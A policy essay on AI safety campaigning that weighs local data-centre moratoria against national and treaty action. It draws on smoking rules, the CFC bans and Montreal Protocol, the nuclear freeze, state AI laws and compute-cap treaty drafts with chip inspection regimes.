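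PauseAI has no Asian branches yet, which is a serious gap for a group that wants a treaty to bind China. Not everyone agrees that AI safety needs large numbers of people. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* recommends concentrating on the 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers, many of whom have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk. A team of three at ControlAI, a British campaign group, talked to parliamentarians about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred of them, from different parties, to back AI safety measures publicly. The extinction argument may work quite well in private meetings, even though it mobilises the public least.

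### Whether to join the campaigns against data centres

Campaigners who fear AI disagree about whether the movement against data centres is an ally, a distraction or a liability.

Activists' effort is certainly growing. In June 2025, Waging Nonviolence (2025) reported that AI safety had no leader like Greta Thunberg to unite people's scattered grievances in one movement. A year later, more than 520 organisations from 48 states asked Congress for a national moratorium on AI data centres, according to Food & Water Watch's *500+ Groups from 47 States Call for Nationwide AI Data Center Moratorium* (2026). About half as many had signed a similar request in December 2025. Local opponents had clearly entered national politics, but they were still asking for a halt to construction rather than limits on AI systems. Some of the growth came from established organisations, such as Greenpeace, adding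 another issue to their work.

Masley thinks the movement against data centres could crowd out better laws. Masley fears that voters will see a candidate who wants to ban data centres as tougher on AI than one who wants to regulate the most dangerous AI systems. Once a politician has received credit for acting on AI by backing a moratorium, a second bill to regulate AI systems may look unnecessary.

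Experiments on climate policy give this worry some support. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) asked people whether they would introduce a carbon tax. In one experiment, about 70 per cent said yes when the tax was the only option, but about 55 per cent did when they could also enrol households in green electricity by default, a much weaker measure. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the weaker measure would achieve. Campaigners might avoid the problem by admitting how little a local moratorium slows AI, but that would make it harder to win support for the moratorium from people who fear AI.

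Other evidence suggests that attention to AI is less limited than Masley fears. In three experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about AI's immediate harms. They didn't test whether reading about immediate harms makes people less concerned about catastrophe, which matters more here. Legislatures can also address both kinds of risk. In its 2025 session, California passed one law on AI companion chatbots and another on catastrophic risks from the most advanced systems.

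The wording of a moratorium also matters. The AI Now Institute notes that the bill by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez would halt construction until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation. Developers who wanted to build again would then have a reason to support such a law, so this moratorium could increase the pressure to regulate AI systems. A local ban that expires after a year doesn't give developers that reason.

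Another of Masley's objections concerns g more directly. Many opponents of data centres believe that AI is a useless fad that wastes water, and people who think AI doesn't work are unlikely to fear that it will become too powerful. Masley also doesn't want the AI safety movement to recruit people with claims it knows to be false, because their reasons for joining would turn out to be wrong. Local campaigns could avoid this by using accurate figures, and some local harms are real, such as air pollution from gas turbines.

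Some people who want a treaty on AI worry that a moratorium championed by Sanders, a democratic socialist, will make all AI regulation look like left-wing environmentalism, and that Republicans will then oppose even measures they might have accepted. So far, opposition to data centres has stayed unusually bipartisan. Brookings points out that Nancy Mace, a Republican member of Congress from South Carolina, has supported a moratorium in her state, while the senior Democrat on the House energy committee has called for a national one. But the national bill has much more partisan sponsors than the local campaigns do, so the risk of losing Republican support grows as the campaign moves to Washington.

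Other activists would join the local campaigns and ask for something in return. One suggestion is to persuade a county commissioner who is already drafting a data centre ban to add a clause forbidding AI companies to release untested systems in the county. The county probably couldn't enforce this, but people arguing over it would ask what an untested system is. This would take little effort, since the residents have already done the organising. But they might feel used, particularly if the clause gave a court grounds to strike down the whole ban.

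These positions are easier to reconcile than they sound. A few specialists could speak at local meetings, correct false claims and invite anyone interested to a separate group, while the rest kept talking to policymakers. The losses Drexler feared would be large only if AI safety groups made local moratoria their main work.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

Nobody has yet published a study that follows opponents of data centres for long enough to estimate f and g. Developers often compare several similar towns before choosing a site, so researchers could compare the chosen town with the runner-up, which never had a campaign. They could survey people in both towns and check a year or two later how many had contacted a politician about AI, joined a group or given money. If the figures were the same in both towns, the campaign would have created no lasting activists on AI. Asking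 participants at the start what else they were working on would give an estimate of f.

An experiment could test whether local campaigners are worth recruiting. An organisation with a list of 2,000 people who had opposed a data centre could invite a random half to a talk on the global dangers of AI, then compare what the two halves did over the following year. If 40 of the invited half became active and 10 of the others did, the invitations would have produced 30 new activists. The organisers could compare this number with the hours they spent, and with the number of activists the same effort produced among people who had never campaigned.

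Masley's fear needs a different test. Researchers could describe a politician to voters, tell half of them that the politician had already supported a data centre moratorium, and ask everyone how much they wanted the politician to regulate AI systems. Voting records would help show whether legislators behave the same way. New York's example can't settle the question, because its governor signed a law on advanced AI systems in December 2025, seven months before ordering the moratorium. States that have restricted data centres but not yet voted on regulating the AI systems inside them will be more useful cases.

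## How local restrictions spread to states, nations and treaties

A local restriction that hardly reduces a global risk can still be worthwhile if larger governments copy it. Drexler accepted that a movement might win in all the democracies, but he saw no way for its success to spread beyond them. The treaty that protected the ozone layer and the nuclear arms agreements of the 1980s bear on whether he was right. Both followed years of action by towns, states and individual nations, though it is hard to say how much that action contributed.

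### Routes upward

Gilardi (2016) describes a consensus among political scientists on three reasons governments copy one another: learning, emulation and competition. Officials learn when they see that a rule has worked somewhere else. They emulate when they copy a place they admire without checking the results. They compete when they change a rule to win business from a neighbour or avoid losing it.

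Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, found that learning, imitation and competition all influenced smoking rules in the 675 largest American cities. Large cities were better at learning from others, while small ones were more likely to imitate and more sensitive to competition.

States can learn from their own cities in the same way. The same two political scientists studied this earlier in *Bottom-Up Federalism* (Shipan and Volden, 2006). They mention New York, where local smoking rules reassured state policymakers because restaurants had stayed in business and nobody had gone to jail.

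Businesses sometimes want a rule to spread. A restaurant owner in a town that restricts smoking may want the whole state to do the same, so that smokers can't eat in the next town instead. A company that sells in every state may prefer one strict national rule to fifty different ones.

A large market can also spread its standards without persuading anyone. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995), after the state's rules on car exhaust. Congress let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country and later let other states adopt them. Car makers needed their Californian customers, and in 1990 Congress raised the national standards towards California's.

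Whether a company sells the stricter version everywhere depends on its costs. Suppose the stricter version costs k dollars more per unit, the company sells q units outside the strict market, and making a separate, cheaper version for those customers costs F dollars a year. The company will sell only the stricter version if

kq < F.

If cleaner exhausts add $50 to the cost of a car and a carmaker sells a million cars outside the state that requires them, fitting them to every car costs an extra $50 million. That is worthwhile if a second production line would cost $80 million. With four million cars, the extra cost is $200 million, so the company will make two versions. The strict market must also be too valuable to abandon, so strict rules are much more likely to spread from California than from Wyoming.

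The effect requires a rule about what companies sell, so a moratorium on data centres can't produce it.

Finally, local votes can influence national politicians even if there is no local rule to copy, because they show what voters want. The campaign for a nuclear freeze relied almost entirely on this.

### How local success can block wider action

A local law can also make wider action less likely. The people who care most about a problem tend to live in the places that act first. Once they have their own law, they may stop campaigning, so state politicians no longer hear from them. Shipan and Volden call this the pressure valve effect. They call the opposite the snowball effect, in which each local law makes a state law more likely.

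The other obstacle is preemption, a higher government's power to override the rules of a lower one. In November 2014 voters in Denton, Texas, banned fracking, a way of extracting gas from rock. Six months later the state barred its cities from banning fracking, and Denton had to repeal its ban. The tobacco industry also used preemption, because it had more influence over state legislatures than over city councils.

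A higher government can set a floor, which is a minimum standard that lower governments may exceed, or a ceiling, which forbids them to set stricter rules. A weak national ceiling could leave people with less protection than they had under local rules, and it would end the local experiments that other places might have copied.

### City smoking rules and state laws

Shipan and Volden tested whether smoking rules in American cities made state laws more or less likely between 1975 and 2000. They studied three kinds of rule: limits on smoking in government buildings, limits on smoking in restaurants, and bans on selling cigarettes singly or outside their original packs, since such sales made cigarettes easier for children to buy. By 2000, between 31 and 40 states had passed each kind.

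For each state and year, they calculated the share of the population living in cities that already had such a rule, counting only cities of more than 50,000 people. They estimated how this share affected the chance that a state without the law would pass it that year. Their model used 2,256 combinations of state, year and type of law, and accounted for the strength of the tobacco and health lobbies, the number of smokers, tobacco farming and the politics of the state government.

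On average, city rules had no detectable effect. But this average concealed two opposite effects, which depended on how professional the state legislature was. A professional legislature has well-paid members, a large staff and long sessions, so its members have time to study what cities are doing. If P is a legislature's score on a scale from 0 to 1, and local rules spread to cover an extra share c of the population, the logarithm of the odds of a state law changes by

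(14.03P − 4.54)c.

Covering more of the population has no effect on the odds of a state law when the state's score, P, is about 0.32. In a state with a score of 0.1, covering another tenth of the population lowers the odds by about 27 per cent. In a state with a score of 0.5, it raises them by about 28 per cent. The average score was only 0.20, and the pressure valve effect was stronger in just over half of the states.

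The results for restaurants, using legislators' pay as the measure of professionalism, show how large the difference can be.

| Legislators' yearly salary | Chance of a state law each year, with no local rules | Chance with half the population covered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | Almost 0% |
| $35,000 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| $70,000 | Less than 2% | More than 16% |

Strong health lobbies at the state capital also seemed to turn local rules into state laws, but the evidence was weaker. When Shipan and Volden analysed the three kinds of rule separately, the effect was clear only for rules on sales of loose cigarettes.

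Some of the apparent pressure valve effect may have a different cause. If campaigners turned to cities because they saw that their state legislature would never act, local rules would be common where state laws were unlikely, even if the rules did nothing to make state laws less likely. Shipan and Volden controlled for the tobacco lobby's strength, but they could not measure everything that leads campaigners to give up on a legislature.

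The influence of neighbouring states and Congress was easier to detect than that of cities. For a state with four neighbours, each neighbour that passed a law raised the odds of the state passing one by 59 per cent. The odds of a state passing a law on loose cigarettes tripled after Congress threatened in 1992 to withhold money from states that let shops sell tobacco to minors.

Shipan and Volden advised health campaigners not to work only at the local level, especially in states with less professional legislatures. The same advice probably applies to other local campaigns. Smoking is an easier case than most because a city's smoking rule protects its own residents, so other places can see it working. A city that bans a globally dangerous line of research has no such local benefit to show.

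### From Oregon's spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which protects living things from ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in refrigerators, foams and especially spray cans.

In June 1975 Oregon became the first state to ban chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in spray cans. Its legislature knew the danger was global. The law's findings, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Oregon Statutes*, mention skin cancer, damage to crops and plankton, and irreversible changes to the world's climate. The ban took effect in 1977, and some shops complained that it would leave them with thousands of dollars of stock they could not sell, according to Source Weekly, an Oregon newspaper. Only about 1 per cent of Americans lived in Oregon, so the direct benefit to the ozone layer was negligible.

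Other restrictions followed quickly. New York required warning labels, and legislators introduced bills in about a dozen states, as Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) describe in *There's Money in the Air*. Johnson Wax, the country's fifth largest maker of aerosol sprays, also announced in the same month as Oregon's ban that it would give up CFCs, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Other companies did the same, which threatened as much as a quarter of the CFC business of DuPont, the world's largest producer.

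The federal government banned most CFC sprays in March 1978, though sprays could still contain CFCs as solvents or active ingredients, according to EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1993). There is little sign that Oregon's example persuaded federal officials. CPSC, the consumer safety agency that shared responsibility for the ban, said federal officials were responding to a National Academy of Sciences report. The ban was also cheap. Officials expected the aerosol industry to lose up to $267 million a year for four years, but thought consumers might save up to $240 million a year. Sweden had announced a similar ban two months before the U.S. ban, according to EarthSky.

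These national bans were not enough. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigerators, car air conditioning and foam had more than offset the drop in their use in spray cans. Most European governments had rejected the American approach, and their companies went on selling CFCs for sprays.

Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that American producers lost 20 per cent of the world market because of the country's ban. Most of that loss probably came from lower American demand rather than displacement of production abroad. CFCs were expensive to ship compared with their price, so companies made them near their customers. When Americans bought less, American factories made less, while European factories kept their existing customers.

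#### Why DuPont changed sides

The American ban left DuPont with too many factories and a product that made little profit. By the late 1970s its scientists had identified several substitutes for the remaining uses, but the company stopped paying for the research because customers would not buy a more expensive chemical while CFCs were still available. DuPont also helped organise an industry group against further regulation.

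In 1985 British scientists reported that a hole in the ozone layer was opening over Antarctica every spring. Nobody had yet proved that CFCs caused the hole, but the news frightened the public and revived the threat of strict American rules. In 1986 DuPont's environmental manager and the head of the industry group concluded that such rules were inevitable unless companies acted first.

DuPont then publicly supported international limits. A strict American law would have restricted DuPont but not its European rivals, whereas a treaty would restrict them all. DuPont also expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs, and few companies had the skill to make them. It needed governments to create a market for the substitutes by limiting CFCs.

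Hammitt (2009), in *The Successful International Response to Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, also thinks that American companies supported a treaty partly because they feared domestic rules would put them at a disadvantage. The threat of national regulation turned the world's largest producer from an opponent of global rules into a supporter. This is the clearest link between local and global action in the ozone case, if "local" includes a single country.

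Some people in the Reagan administration still resisted a treaty. According to NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior*, a campaigner's account, the cabinet member Donald Hodel favoured "personal protection" instead. NRDC told reporters that this meant hats and sunglasses, and the ridicule helped to defeat the idea. NRDC concluded from the earlier spray can ban that domestic action could support the call for global action.

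#### What the treaty added

In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones comply.

Countries that joined also had to restrict trade in CFCs with those that did not. According to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*, this was meant to stop companies from moving their factories to countries outside the treaty. The restrictions reduced such moves and gave countries that needed CFCs a reason to join. In a 1997 paper, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, called this use of them novel. The treaty would take effect only once countries responsible for two thirds of the world's consumption had ratified it, so no small group had to restrict itself alone.

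The treaty did not reward countries for acting early, because it required each country to cut by the same percentage from its 1986 level. The United States had already removed CFCs from most of its spray cans by then, so it had to make cuts in harder areas, while European countries could start with sprays. Suppose two countries each used 100 units, and one cut to 70 before the baseline year. A 50 per cent cut would then allow the early mover 35 units and the other country 50. Governments that expect a treaty to work this way have a reason to delay their own restrictions.

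#### How much the local bans contributed

DuPont had identified substitutes years before the ozone treaty, and governments signed it before scientists had settled the cause of the ozone hole. These events don't fit the conventional story, summarised by Pielke in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, in which scientists became certain, the public demanded action, and regulation then led companies to invent substitutes. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, sees some truth in the view that regulation forced companies to innovate, but thinks it neglects the power companies had because they controlled the technology.

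Oregon's law was probably not necessary for any of this, since the science, the consumer boycotts and the National Academy's report would very likely have led to a federal ban anyway. The federal ban mattered more, because it made CFCs less profitable and showed that Americans could do without them in their largest use. Even so, almost nothing happened for several years until the discovery of the ozone hole restarted the process.

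Conditions for restricting CFCs were also unusually favorable. Only a few companies made CFCs, mostly in rich countries, and the largest expected to profit from selling substitutes. CFCs were useful, but no government thought giving them up would cause it to lose a war.

### The nuclear freeze campaign

Nuclear weapons are closer to Drexler's concern, because a country that gives them up might endanger itself. In December 1979 the researcher Randall Forsberg urged American peace groups to stop asking for a halt by the United States alone and to demand that both superpowers freeze the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons. The two governments could negotiate reductions later.

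With this wording, the towns that voted for the freeze were asking their national government to negotiate an agreement that would also bind the rival. They restricted nothing within their own borders. Drexler criticised local restrictions, but he approved of local pressure for this kind of purpose.

#### From town meetings to Congress

Voters in three state senate districts in western Massachusetts first voted on the freeze in November 1980. It won by 59 per cent to 41, according to Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable*. Ronald Reagan, who had promised to build up the country's weapons, won the presidency on the same day. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities in these districts that voted for Reagan.

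In March 1982, Vermont's town meetings considered a nuclear freeze alongside their budgets and disputes over rubbish dumps. The motion asked the state's members of Congress to urge Reagan to propose a mutual freeze to the Soviet Union, according to The Commons' *How Vermont ended the Cold War and other lessons in grassroots power*. About 160 towns approved it. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, gives the number of towns that voted as 180, while Time's *In town meetings, citizens take a stand against nuclear arms* gives 192.

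The campaign then grew quickly. Between 750,000 and a million people attended a rally in New York that June. In the autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states that voted on it, in ballots that covered about a third of the American electorate. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and at least one house of the legislature in 23 states had endorsed it.

In 1982 the House of Representatives rejected an "immediate freeze" by only two votes, according to a textbook by Hewitt and Lawson. It passed a freeze resolution the following spring, but the Republican-majority Senate defeated one. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform and lost the presidential election heavily. By the late 1980s the campaign had faded, and the American and Soviet governments never negotiated the freeze it had asked for.

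#### What historians credit the campaign with

In December 1987, Reagan nevertheless signed a treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that eliminated a whole class of medium-range missiles. In 1991 his successor, George H. W. Bush, signed START I, which cut long-range weapons. Bush credited "peace through strength", meaning the military build-up. Wittner, who gives the peace movement more credit than most historians do, thinks public pressure in America and Europe made disarmament a priority for the Reagan administration, which had begun with little interest in it.

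There is good evidence that the freeze worried the White House. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, told Wittner that officials had made "a huge effort" against it, sending senior staff around the country to argue on the radio and at universities. *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation* (Knopf, 1998) found in a statistical analysis of the Cold War that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek arms talks.

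But worried officials may seek better publicity instead of changing their policy. Peterson (2011), in *Peace Through Strength or Strength Through Peace?*, argues that the White House treated the freeze as a problem of domestic politics and tried to split its supporters, for instance by appealing to religious supporters on abortion and school prayer. In a memo that Maar found, an aide proposed adopting the freeze's language to "win the propaganda battle". *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) similarly finds that, after the backlash, the administration reworked its ideas about nuclear stability to make its existing policies look legitimate.

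Insincere offers can still have consequences. In November 1981 Reagan proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would remove its medium-range missiles and the United States would not deploy new ones in Europe. Some of his officials expected the Soviets to refuse, and several admitted they wanted to calm European protesters. When Gorbachev accepted something similar in 1987, Secretary of State George Shultz thought backing out would be "political dynamite", according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*. This is stronger evidence for Wittner's general case than for the freeze campaign's influence, because Reagan made the offer before Vermont voted and was responding mainly to protests in Europe.

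The campaign's influence on Congress is easier to see. In December 1982 Congress held up money for the MX, a new long-range missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, called this the first time a modern president had lost a vote on an important weapon, and linked it to the freeze. The administration eventually got 50 of the 200 missiles it wanted, and only after it promised to take arms talks seriously. However, many members of Congress also objected to where the missiles would be based, and Peterson points out that the wider arms build-up continued.

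Peterson thinks Wittner gives the campaign too much credit, because the campaign had weakened before the 1984 election and did not influence policy in Reagan's second term, when he signed the treaty. Maar thinks the campaign was effective but lost control of its idea. Politicians used the freeze to win elections and then watered it down, and in 1983 Reagan took over the issue by promising a shield against missiles, which critics called Star Wars. *Dreams for a Decade*, a later history, credits both activists and the leaders who themselves wanted to abolish nuclear weapons.

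The freeze campaign probably helped bring a reluctant government to the negotiating table and limited one weapon. It can't explain the treaties by itself, since they also required a Soviet leader willing to make large concessions. Gorbachev met Western peace campaigners and said he had learned from them, but the votes in Vermont had not brought him to power. This partly answers Drexler, because the campaign got some restraint from a repressive rival without having any power there, though only after the rival's own politics had changed.

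### State laws on AI and federal preemption

State laws on advanced AI have moved further towards national and international rules than local moratoria on data centres have. The main example is California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train AI systems with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

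These companies must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as dangers that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause a billion dollars of damage. The companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation.

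New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden companies to release a system that posed an unreasonable risk of causing great harm. Before signing it that December, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's law. The final version drops the ban on risky releases, but it gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. It takes effect in January 2027.

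New York copied another state, which made its own law weaker. When companies and officials want the same rule everywhere, the strictest place may have to accept a weaker one.

#### A California effect for AI

Rules of this kind suit the California effect well because a safety test or a published plan costs about the same whether a system has a million users or a billion. The extra cost of applying the rules outside California, kq in the earlier formula, is therefore close to zero. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies, published in July 2025, calls for a similar safety plan, which gives companies another reason to write a single plan for both places.

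The effect would be weaker for a rule that made a system much less useful or delayed its release. A company can keep some products out of a strict market, as Meta did in 2024 when it withheld a new AI system from the European Union because of regulatory uncertainty. It can also use a powerful system internally without selling it. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large companies to submit summaries of the risks from internal use to the state.

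SB 53 also forbids California's cities and counties from making their own rules on how AI companies manage catastrophic risks, so activists there could not get a county to ban untested systems, even if the county were willing.

#### Attempts to override the states

Many AI companies and investors want one national rule instead of fifty state ones. DuPont also wanted a single rule, but it expected to profit from a strict one. The AI industry has mostly campaigned for a light national rule that would also stop states from setting stricter ones.

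In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed this provision in July by 99 votes to 1. Opponents included Republicans who wanted their states to be able to protect children and musicians. Later that year, supporters tried to add a provision overriding state AI laws to the annual defence bill, but failed again.

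In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the states' laws stayed in force. The order also asked for a draft federal law that would override them but leave states in charge of child safety and, except for general changes to permits, data centres. Such a law would therefore probably have left New York's moratorium on large data centres in place.

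By early December 2026, the major bills before Congress had become very different from the ten-year ban. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described three of them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a federal regulator that could block dangerous systems, and none would override stronger state laws, so California or New York could still go further.

| Proposal | What it would do |
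|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Create a regulator, but set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Require approval before a company releases an advanced system |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms |

None of the three bills is law, and only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican backer. If a bill comes close to passing, companies may offer to support it in return for a limit on how strict state rules can be. Campaigners would then have to decide whether the national rule was strong enough to justify accepting that limit.

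Even an unsuccessful federal bill may affect the states. A later study by McCann, Shipan and Volden, described in the USC Bedrosian Center's *Are States the Little Engines that Could?*, found that debates in Congress made states with less professional legislatures and weaker health lobbies less likely to pass their own reforms, perhaps because they hoped Congress would act instead. California and New York have two of the most professional legislatures in the country, so they will probably keep legislating on AI whatever Congress does, but smaller states may wait.

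## Worldwide agreements as the target of local pressure

Drexler saw more promise in pressing governments to negotiate a worldwide ban that every side could verify. He thought this might work for nuclear weapons, but he had two objections to trying it with nanotechnology or AI.

One obstacle to a worldwide agreement was that nobody could say where the forbidden research begins. Nuclear weapons need certain isotopes of rare metals, so negotiators can distinguish weapons production from other industry. Nanotechnology and AI have no such marker, because each grows out of ordinary research in small, useful steps.

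He also thought inspectors would have too little to look for. The size of reactors and missiles limits how big a force a country can hide, but replicators and software are much easier to hide, so no government could be sure that "some hacker in a basement" wasn't close to a breakthrough. To check such a ban, each side's experts would have to inspect the other's laboratories constantly, a relationship as close as working together.

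Both objections still apply to most of biology. A laboratory that makes viruses more dangerous uses much the same equipment as one that develops vaccines, and the 1972 treaty on biological weapons had no effective inspections to expose the Soviet programme. AI has turned out differently, at least for now, because the most advanced systems need thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. An AI treaty could therefore rely on controlling chips, much as nuclear treaties rely on controlling rare isotopes.

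### Computing power as the dividing line

Training an AI system takes an enormous number of simple calculations, such as multiplications, which engineers call floating-point operations, or FLOP. Systems trained with more of them tend to be more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals for treaties on advanced AI and found that most use the number of training operations to decide which systems to regulate. The link between operations and capability is only an observed pattern, and the number of operations is a poor guide to how dangerous a particular system is. But companies can calculate that number before training starts, when nobody can reliably predict what the finished system will be able to do.

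This partly answers Drexler's first objection, because a treaty can use a line that isn't natural as long as people can measure it. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, although a 151-kiloton bomb is hardly a different kind of weapon from a 150-kiloton one.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky helped to found. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is meant to stop anyone from building an AI clever enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers would need permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and inspectors would monitor them. Runs below 10²² would be unrestricted.

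*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a draft written two years earlier, begins its ban at the same point. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint international laboratory go above 10²³ and would ban everything above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

| Proposal or law | Special rules begin at | Ban begins at |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ |
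| Bilge | 10²³ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| European Union's AI Act | 10²⁵ | No ban |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | No ban |

The two lowest bans start at 10²⁴ training operations, a hundredth of the size that California regulates. By mid-2025, companies had already trained between 50 and 100 systems with more than that. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and better methods keep getting more capability out of each operation. Under their proposal, people could keep using the existing systems but could not train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

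### What inspectors would count

A limit on training is useless if countries can't check it, so most of the draft concerns chips. The procedure has five main parts:

1. Within 120 days, each government finds every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, a chip made by the American company Nvidia, and registers it at a declared site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. Owners of small groups may have to move their chips to a larger data centre and use them remotely.
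2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared site and watch the destruction of old ones.
3. At each site, inspectors check what the chips are doing. They can measure electricity use and network traffic, install cameras, and repeat some of the work that the operator has declared. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator has to switch them off.
4. A developer who wants to train a system in the monitored range hands over the code and data for review. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve in writing before training starts.
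5. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for secret sites. A country accused of hiding one has to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the agreement's council ordering an inspection.

With 2025 methods, training an AI system requires much faster connections between chips than running one does. Inspectors could therefore limit a site to running finished systems for customers by requiring slow cables between its chips.

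The limit of 16 chips follows from the training thresholds. If n chips each perform s operations a second and spend a fraction u of their time on useful work, a training run of C operations takes

C ÷ (n × s × u) seconds.

An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. At 50 per cent use, sixteen of them would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unregistered set of chips could therefore break the rules on monitored training long before reaching the banned level.

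The same formula shows which violations would be easiest to catch. Training with 10²⁶ operations in a hundred days takes nearly 12,000 H100s, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre that size from its buildings and electricity use. But 10²⁴ operations in a hundred days takes only about 116 chips. They are unsure whether anyone could reliably find a group of 1,000 chips, and they expect groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Governments could therefore enforce a treaty much more confidently against the largest training runs than against runs just above its limit.

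The draft also comes close to the intimate inspection that Drexler thought a ban would need. Besides the inspectors in data centres, it would allow American and Chinese auditors to work inside organisations that used to do AI research. But at first only the United States and China would sit on the council that orders the 24-hour inspections, and both would have to agree to each one. Either country could block an inspection of its own sites, leaving the other to rely on intelligence gathering.

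### Where Drexler's objections return

AI progress depends on more than chips, because researchers keep finding methods that achieve the same result with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. At the eight-month rate, 10²⁴ operations in November 2025 would have achieved roughly what took 8 × 10²⁴ in November 2023, when Miotti proposed 10²⁴ as the limit. Miotti's draft therefore has governments review the limit at least once a year.

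Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes here only for himself, used the estimate to work out how long a limit on computing power might last. Suppose the leading countries stop, but a secret project elsewhere has a fraction f of their computing power and keeps finding better methods. If h is the halving time, the project catches up after

h × log₂(1/f).

| Secret project's share of the leader's computing power | Halving time of 5 months | 8 months | 14 months |
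|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 years | 2.2 years | 3.9 years |
| 1% | 2.8 years | 4.4 years | 7.8 years |

These times may be too short, since the secret project would have to match the recent pace of the whole field with fewer people and chips. But AI systems that do research themselves could speed the project up.

If this progress continued, governments would have to keep lowering the limit until it covered ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try. Their draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips, and ways to spread training over many small sites.

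Drexler's first objection applies to these research limits. The draft permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, and restricts work that makes AI more capable in general. A method that helps a computer learn from fewer X-rays might improve both diagnosis and AI's general capabilities. A technical body would decide which research to allow, but it would have to keep making the distinctions that Drexler thought nobody could agree on.

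The second objection also applies again, because a few people can work on a new idea without a large data centre. Scher and colleagues respond that few people have the necessary skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these people, track their jobs, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. This is more practical than searching every basement, but Carlsmith warns that the surveillance needed to be highly confident that nobody was doing secret research anywhere would itself be frightening.

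In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could concentrate on training, because it was not obvious that existing AI could do much to help build superintelligence. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so an agreement reached today would probably also have to check what people ask finished systems to do. Scher and colleagues expected such checks to be harder and more invasive.

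### A ban or a conditional treaty

Scholefield and two co-authors proposed a milder agreement in March 2025. Under their conditional treaty, AI development above a computing threshold would face strict oversight instead of a ban. Auditors would examine the AI system and how the company prevents theft and manages risk. A network of national AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced systems, could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

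Governments might accept this more readily, because companies could continue as long as their systems passed. However, someone would have to decide what counts as passing, whereas inspectors can count chips without judging whether a system is dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests for dangerous abilities are immature, and they quote the British institute's statement that such tests can't certify a system as safe. A system that fails to help with a biological weapon in a test is probably safe in that respect, but one that answers the questions correctly may still be unable to help an amateur make one.

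Spying makes conditional permission even harder. A national regulator can examine rival companies' secrets and keep them confidential, but Carlsmith doubts that this would work between enemy countries. If Chinese officials helped judge whether an American system was safe, the American government would expect its methods to reach China's own AI projects. Each safety institute could avoid this by testing only its own country's systems and accepting the other institutes' results, but then China would have to trust American officials to halt an American company.

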